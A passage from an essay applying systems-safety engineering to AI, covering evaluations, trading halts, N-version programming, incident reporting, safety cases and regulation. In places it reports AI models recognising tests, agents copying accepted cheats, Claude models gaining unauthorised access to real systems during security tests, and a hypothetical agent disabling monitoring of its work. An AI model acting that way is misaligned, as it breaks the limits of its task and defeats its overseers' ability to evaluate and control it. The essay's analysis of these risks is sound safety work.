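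The systems approach has one good answer, which is Leveson's preference for removing a hazard over controlling it. An agent without an internet connection cannot attack a distant computer, whatever its aims. Model-level researchers have begun to do something similar inside the model. Anthropic's blog describes a way to confine dangerous knowledge to separate modules, which a company can switch off. If the method works as intended, a model without the module lacks that knowledge, so safety doesn't depend on the model refusing to share it.

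Alignment training can be seen as a control loop in which the developer is the controller, the model is the process, and evaluations supply the feedback. When Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% because it recognised the tests, the developer's process model was at risk of becoming wrong, much like that of the operators at Moerdijk. Training a model on its own test is like adjusting a gauge until it shows the desired pressure. Interpretability provides a second source of feedback, and a safety engineer would ask whether the same fault could distort both.

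Kroll and colleagues themselves ask whether STAMP needs changes for AI software whose behaviour comes from examples instead of written rules. They also warn that a more detailed analysis makes people more likely to assume that a system that passes it is safe.

### The dispute over existential risk

People who use systems methods disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Kroll and colleagues reject framing the problem around this possibility. They describe that framing as concern about "speculative future AI inventions", promoted by an influential community with a narrow set of technical solutions. They think it diverts attention from harm in real systems, much of which falls on people who are already badly treated.

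Other researchers use the same methods to study the most extreme risks. Barrett's and Carlucci's teams both applied STPA to loss of control, and neither considered the subject a distraction.

The argument about attention may be right, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Leveson and Thomas have analysts name the losses first and then assume the worst case, so an analyst who follows them should not exclude a loss just because it has never happened. Kroll and colleagues have a stronger case when they insist on specific, real systems. There is no identifiable controller who could act on "superintelligence takes over", but there is one for "an AI company's own coding agent disables the monitoring of its work", which Carlucci's team could analyse from public documents.

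### How wide should "safety" be?

The word "safety" may stop being useful if it covers every harm that AI might contribute to. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) examine how far its meaning has broadened from that used in traditional safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment.

*Concept creep* is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children, but now also covers single incidents and aggression between adults at work. Fearnley and Habli find that the concept of AI safety has widened to include new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder ones, such as harm to people's mood.

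Fearnley and Habli see benefits in widening the concept of safety. A developer who has to say which harms a safety claim covers, and for whom, makes a clearer claim. But a field responsible for everything may do none of it well. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and help laid-off workers. Mixing goals also makes it easier for a company to present an increase in a model's general ability as an advance in safety. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could lose its practical meaning.

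Critics sometimes object that the systems approach adds new harms to the traditional definition of safety, but mainstream AI safety does this too. Dobbe's concerns include inequality and damage to democracy, which the traditional definition leaves out. By Fearnley and Habli's account, extinction through misaligned AI is also an addition to that definition.

A wider boundary also does not require a longer list of harms. Leveson's explanations of the Cali air crash extend to worldwide navigation standards, but the loss they explain is the death of the people on board. Conversely, a laboratory can test a single model for dozens of harms, from bomb recipes to rudeness. The central claim of the systems approach is about where to look for causes, so concept creep does not undermine it.

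The list of losses does need limits. One test for including a loss is whether the analyst can say who would act differently because it is listed, and what would count as an improvement. "Harm to democracy" fails this test, but "a chatbot tells voters the wrong date for an election" passes because the chatbot's developer and the election office could both act on it, and anyone could check the answers. The test leaves some real but diffuse harms outside the analysis, and people will have to deal with those as questions of politics or ethics.

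### Which risks need work on the model, the system or both?

Even if every AI model did exactly what its developer intended, a government could use accurate facial recognition to persecute people, and the hundred farms could drain their river using a correct forecast. Gradual disempowerment could also happen, since it doesn't depend on a model behaving in unintended ways. Dobbe and Kroll are right that these risks require work on the system.

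But critics can also blame the system too quickly. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, argues that well-aligned models do harm in badly run institutions. One of his examples is a hiring tool that marked down candidates from women's colleges, which he attributes to biased past decisions and poor oversight rather than to a technical failure. Yet a developer could have found the fault by testing the model alone, with pairs of applications that differed only in the name of the college.

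If a model could hide its aims from every test, even careful, honest and well-funded organisations would be acting on false information. They could keep the model away from anything dangerous, but they would depend on its aims once they gave it important work. Reducing this risk requires work on the model itself, which better management cannot replace.

Many cases fall between the two. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through a group, but the choice of model made a large difference. Nearly all the agents running one model cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, while none running Claude Opus 5.5 did. Changing the system also helped, because far fewer of the first model's agents copied cheats when a reviewer had checked them and rejected nearly all of them.

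Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes clearer cases. In three incidents that the company reported in July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside firm's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet, and the testers had deliberately turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. In a fourth incident, the UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

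Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The correct setting would probably have prevented the first three incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do, but not the fourth, in which the connection was intentional. To prevent the fourth, the testers needed tighter limits on what the model could reach, a model that would respect the limits of its task, or preferably both.

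## Which safeguards work at the level of the whole system?

Sealing a test environment off from the internet weakens a connection between parts of a system so that problems in one part cannot spread to the next. Engineers have used the same approach for much longer on power grids and stock markets, where there is some record of how well it works.

### Buffers and islands

A *buffer* is a reserve, such as a warehouse's stock or a data centre's battery, that keeps one part of a system going for a while after another part it depends on stops. Its value depends on what people can do in that time. A ten-minute battery is enough if a generator starts within a minute, but it is of little use in a two-day blackout without one. Because the reserve is unused on most days, people are tempted to cut it. A buffer can also protect its owner by passing the disturbance on to other parts of the system, as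 the data centres' batteries did in Northern Virginia.

*Islanding* splits a grid into sections that can run alone. On 28 April 2025, the lines between Spain and France disconnected automatically while the Spanish grid was collapsing. Spain, Portugal and a small area of France lost power, but the rest of Europe did not. An islanded section cannot draw power from its neighbours, just when it may need it most. If it has 800 megawatts of generation and 1,000 megawatts of demand, it has to disconnect 200 megawatts of demand within seconds, or all its customers will probably lose power.

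For AI, the equivalent safeguard is to limit what a system may do without a person. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for this "bounded autonomy" in critical infrastructure because AI copes badly with cascading failures that go beyond its training when it is designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent. The United States and six allied countries also advise infrastructure operators to plan fail-safes for any AI they add, Utility Dive reports. Both recommendations are presented without a trial to support them, and both depend on people who can still run the plant by hand.

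### Did trading halts work in March 2020?

A *circuit breaker* on a stock market pauses all trading after a steep fall in prices. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The flash crash of 2010 did not trigger the breaker, which then required a 10% fall. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020), the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better, and the exchanges tightened the thresholds. The new rules had their first real test when Covid-19 reached the markets:

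| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Index at the close, against the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m., one second after opening | −12% |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator studied these halts at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. However, the group's members were judging their own mechanism, and their advisers came from investment and trading firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Virtu.

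Economists worry that circuit breakers create a *magnet effect*, in which traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it locks them in, and their selling brings it closer. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled a market with and without a breaker. In the model with a breaker, price swings grew sharply as the threshold approached, and they report that market data support this. They also found that a breaker could raise or lower investors' overall welfare.

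Studies disagree about whether the magnet effect appeared in March 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. The WFE, a trade body for stock exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Faster falls are weak evidence of the effect, since worsening news could also cause them.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives the most useful account of the benefits and drawbacks of halting trading across a market. When trading resumed after a halt, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most.

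The halts probably helped buyers to return but caused some disorder when trading resumed. They could not remove the cause of the fall, a pandemic that was closing much of the economy. The flash crash had no such cause, so a much shorter pause could be enough. Hui Chen, who led the modelling study, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether it had been necessary to stop the market so often during "a major fundamental shock".

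The halts also exposed a mismatch between safeguards. E-mini futures could fall only 5% in overnight trading, while shares could fall 7% before the exchanges halted them. The futures exchange has since raised its limit to 7%. It also reopens five minutes before the stock market after a halt, so that share traders have a futures price to refer to. Because every halt depends on one index, the working group asked for a second, independent calculation of it.

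### Separate programs with the same faults

Diversity is the usual remedy for a flaw that many parts share, which halts and buffers do not remove. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the answer that the majority give. As with backup pumps, this protects the system only if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar signals and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began, and the researchers then ran it on a million more.

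Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 tests in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255 such tests, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and a Californian program failed on all of them. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

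About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program could do by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is zero if that point is at the end of the line, and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the second case. The specification did not cause this mistake. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately tend to make the same mistakes on them.

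Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one short program and that their result does not mean diversity never works. When some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed what they did. The experiment shows only that nobody can assume programs will fail independently just because their developers worked separately.

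Testing cannot always establish that a system is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that the most demanding systems need failure rates too low to measure. Running one copy for a billion hours would take over 100,000 years.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and that people are experimenting with this. Versions from one model would probably share more faults than the students' versions did.

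An organisation with two AI suppliers can measure how often they fail together, and it can also compare their outputs to detect errors rather than to outvote them. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If the programs disagreed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

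This works only where there is a safe state to fall back on, and it takes labour. In the earlier example of a bank that checks one model with another, the two would disagree in about 12% of cases, and staff would have to examine each of them. The check would still miss errors that both models shared. A different kind of check may be more effective, as a gauge below the last farm would be in the invented valley.

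### Reporting near misses

People find faults in a shared system sooner if they tell one another about the problems they encounter. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

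The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it accounts of their own mistakes and close calls. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish them, and it removes their names from the reports. In return for a prompt report, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that did not involve an accident or a crime. The system has collected more than two million reports.

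The effect of voluntary incident reporting on aviation accidents is hard to isolate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The reports also cannot show how often incidents happen, since a doubling could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that crews have become more willing to report. They do provide detail about incidents that did not end in a crash.

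Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health.

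Both schemes concentrate on grave harm. California's definition does include one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe. But it doesn't cover a case where a nurse notices an AI's wrong dose in time. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept more kinds of event but rely heavily on news coverage, which rarely includes mistakes that somebody caught.

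The part of the aviation system most worth copying is how it encourages people to report close calls. Somebody other than the enforcer receives the report, and the law protects the person who sent it. A hospital or utility that uses AI may fear lawsuits, and its supplier may fear losing customers, so neither has much reason to report a close call without both protections.

### Watching the assumptions

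Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) looks for earlier signs. Companies often track general figures such as the maintenance backlog. NASA was collecting 600 measures a month before it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and by her account none of them helped predict the loss.

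Her method begins with the assumptions that made the original safety analysis come out well, which an STPA can supply. For each one, engineers take *shaping actions* to keep it true and *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure. They also set *signposts*, which are foreseeable changes, such as new construction, that trigger a fresh review. What remains goes on a list, together with how and when somebody will check it and what they will do if it has failed. For the invented valley, part of the list might read:

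| Assumption | Check | When | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms leave part of their permits unused | Add up the pump meters | Daily | Limit each farm to its share of the inflow |
| Farmers carry out an order to cut within an hour | Send a practice order | Monthly | Connect the order directly to the pumps |
| The forecast supplier has not changed its sources | Ask the supplier | Before each season | Test the schedulers on the new forecast |

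Leveson wants responses to warnings agreed in advance because people explain warnings away. At the Bhopal pesticide plant in India, someone turned off the refrigeration for a toxic chemical, probably to save money, and staff raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match. An audit had listed many of the plant's defects two years before the 1984 gas leak, but the company never made sure anyone fixed them.

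Leveson also advises keeping an assumption on the list even if its failure seems unlikely. The analyst asks only whether it could fail during the life of the system. This guards against false precision, but nearly anything could fail, so the list may grow long. An early version of the method produced 250 risks for one part of NASA's management. She says most needed no continual checking once engineers had dealt with them through shaping and hedging.

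The best trial Leveson reports took place at a drinking water plant, where Ioannis Dokas and colleagues used a related method. They identified 43 warning signs, six of which the plant already used. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. The trial shows that the method can find signs that experienced people value, but it doesn't show that those signs have prevented an accident. Leveson calls part of her evidence anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluations.

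### Experimenting on an ecosystem

The original assumption about an ecosystem may never have had much support. The valley's limit of 5 cubic metres a second, for example, may rest on such an assumption. *Adaptive management*, which Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed in the 1970s, treats such a policy as an experiment. Rist, in *Adaptive management*, defines it as managing natural resources in a way that deliberately increases knowledge.

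Suppose the basin authority managed two similar rivers. It would first write down how many fish it expected at different flows. Over several summers it would let one river fall to 5 and keep the other at 8, count the fish in both, and then change the limit if the results called for it. If it applied the same limit to both rivers from the start, it might never learn that another would have been better.

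Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, from desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most had failed in the sense that nobody ever carried out an experiment, and the few that did had serious problems with monitoring. He gave three main reasons: agencies lacked the resources to monitor on the scale needed, decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and few individuals would do the hard work of leading a complicated programme.

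Officials hesitate to run experiments like the one in the valley. If 5 is too low, the experiment will kill fish in the first river, and the authority will have done it on purpose. The answer may also come late. In *Appraising Adaptive Management*, Lee (1999) accepts that field experiments can support strong conclusions, but warns that the learning "may not produce timely prediction or control".

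Walters's count is better evidence about institutions than about adaptive management itself, since experiments that never began could not show whether the method works. But a safeguard that agencies seldom manage to carry out is of little practical use. *Adaptive management of biological systems*, a structured review, also concluded that the method had only rarely improved outcomes for biodiversity. In *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai propose criteria for deciding which problems suit the method.

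Involving the people affected seems to help. In *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters was unsurprised that a participatory approach had done very well, though he added that participation is not enough by itself. California's law on marine reserves required an adaptive approach, and many people helped choose the sites, but there was little commitment to monitoring whether the reserves did any good.

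### Safety cases for a system in its setting

An *assurance case* brings these kinds of evidence together. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) explains that such a case justifies claims about a system with an argument and evidence. Engineers call it a *safety case* if its main claim concerns safety.

A safety claim has to be about a system in use. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) argues that engineers can state how accurate a sensor is, but safety is largely meaningful only for a whole system. Researchers at the University of York have published separate methods for components and whole systems. AMLAS covers a machine-learned component, from its requirements and training data to its testing and installation. SACE covers the autonomous system around that component, starting with a description of the setting in which the system will work,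 and requires evidence about what happens if the system leaves that setting.

A safety case for the imagined camera model that looks for jellyfish at Gravelines would show how many swarms it detects at night, in storms and through a dirty lens. A safety case for the whole system would need to show that the plant and the grid can cope with a swarm. That would require evidence about the boats, their crews, the grid's reserve and who would notice if the camera failed.

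The plant's owner does not have to write all of this. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds its own case on those of its suppliers. The connections between modules need the closest reading, because the modules may rest on conflicting assumptions. If the camera's supplier assumed clear water and the plant stirs up sand, each document may be sound on its own, but the conclusion drawn from them together may still be wrong.

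A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for it the year before. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Paying a reviewer to look for hazards missing from the case adds to the cost. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that assurance is already often slow and expensive, but want it to be more rigorous, partly because they think a rigorous argument can guide the design from the start.

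### What the law means by systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk usually means that the failure of one bank or market could bring down others. The EU's AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and have a large effect on the EU's market or society. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

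By this definition, a hundred simple schedulers that together drain a river pose no systemic risk, even if they kill many fish. The Act's separate rules for AI used as a safety component in supplying water or electricity may cover them. But those rules apply to each AI system and its use, and are not designed to detect when a hundred individually acceptable systems rely on the same forecast.

The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, puts most of its safety duties on the model's developer. Before release, the developer must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, test the model, protect it from theft and report to the EU's AI Office. After release, it must keep monitoring the model. The code extends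 a little beyond the single model. For example, developers are expected to consider whether their model might collude with other AI systems, though they can do little more than that because they cannot see most of those systems.

The main American proposals have a similar focus. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three measures before Congress that would each create a regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest beyond the model by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and making developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability could give a developer a reason to care how a hospital or a utility uses its product, but the duties would still fall on the developer.

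In their December 2026 paper on infrastructure, Pendleton and colleagues advise governments, businesses and other organisations, drawing on established practice for bringing new technology into critical systems. Their most distinctive advice is to build in protection now, before AI becomes too costly to change or remove. Utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with attacks ever since, and Pendleton and colleagues see the pattern repeating with AI. They also expect AI to displace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

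ARI (2026), an American policy group, argues that the government should designate AI infrastructure itself as a critical sector, because existing rules do not manage risks that run across the whole sector. The designation would create ways for companies and agencies to coordinate. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. They include strengthening basic cybersecurity and using AI to defend industrial equipment. The coalition represents the cybersecurity industry, so its members could profit from some of these measures.

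Britain has funded research on the wider problem through a grant programme for "systemic AI safety", which its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) opened in 2024. Each project could receive up to £200,000. Grants of that size can produce methods and pilot studies, but someone with authority over a power grid or a hospital would still have to adopt the methods.

### When nobody controls the whole

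Most of these safeguards need someone to impose them, pay for them or act on the results. For a coupled system that crosses industries and borders, there may be no one to do this. One answer is to create a central regulator with wide powers. Another is *polycentric governance*, in which many decision-making centres each have some independence and take account of one another. This approach was studied by Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources.

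Ostrom's best evidence comes from irrigation. She and her colleagues compared more than a hundred irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by a government agency. On average, the farmers' systems produced more crops and delivered water more reliably to the fields furthest from the source, although the agency's systems were often better engineered. The farmers knew the land, helped make the rules and could see who was taking too much water.

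Nobody randomly assigned management of the Nepalese systems, so farmers may have kept control where the systems were easier to manage. Ostrom also found that local management works best when users can watch one another, penalties start small and rise, and higher authorities respect the users' right to organise. She favoured nesting local bodies within larger ones where one group's choices affect another.

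Farmers in the invented valley could meet most of these conditions once they shared their meter readings. Data centres on a grid fit them less well, because a data centre that disconnects protects its own computers while everyone else bears the risk. Central rules have also worked well where the cause of harm is known and few firms produce it, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They work less well where the right answer depends on local facts that the regulator cannot see, or where a law requires learning but nobody commits to the monitoring, as with California's marine reserves.

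For AI, the two approaches suit different jobs. A hospital knows better than a regulator which of its tasks it can safely stop. But it cannot easily trace its suppliers' suppliers, or learn that many other hospitals have just had the same near miss. Someone with access to all the hospitals and suppliers has to collect that information, and probably needs legal power to demand it.

America's trading halts show how the two can fit together. Many exchanges run the stock market, and they adopted common rules for halts that the SEC had to approve. Futures trade on another exchange under another regulator. The mismatch between the 5% and 7% limits was between the stock and futures markets, and a task force of about 45 people from both markets worked out how to fix it. The SEC's staff had asked for the group in late 2019, a few months before the crash, so its members were already meeting when the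 first halt came.
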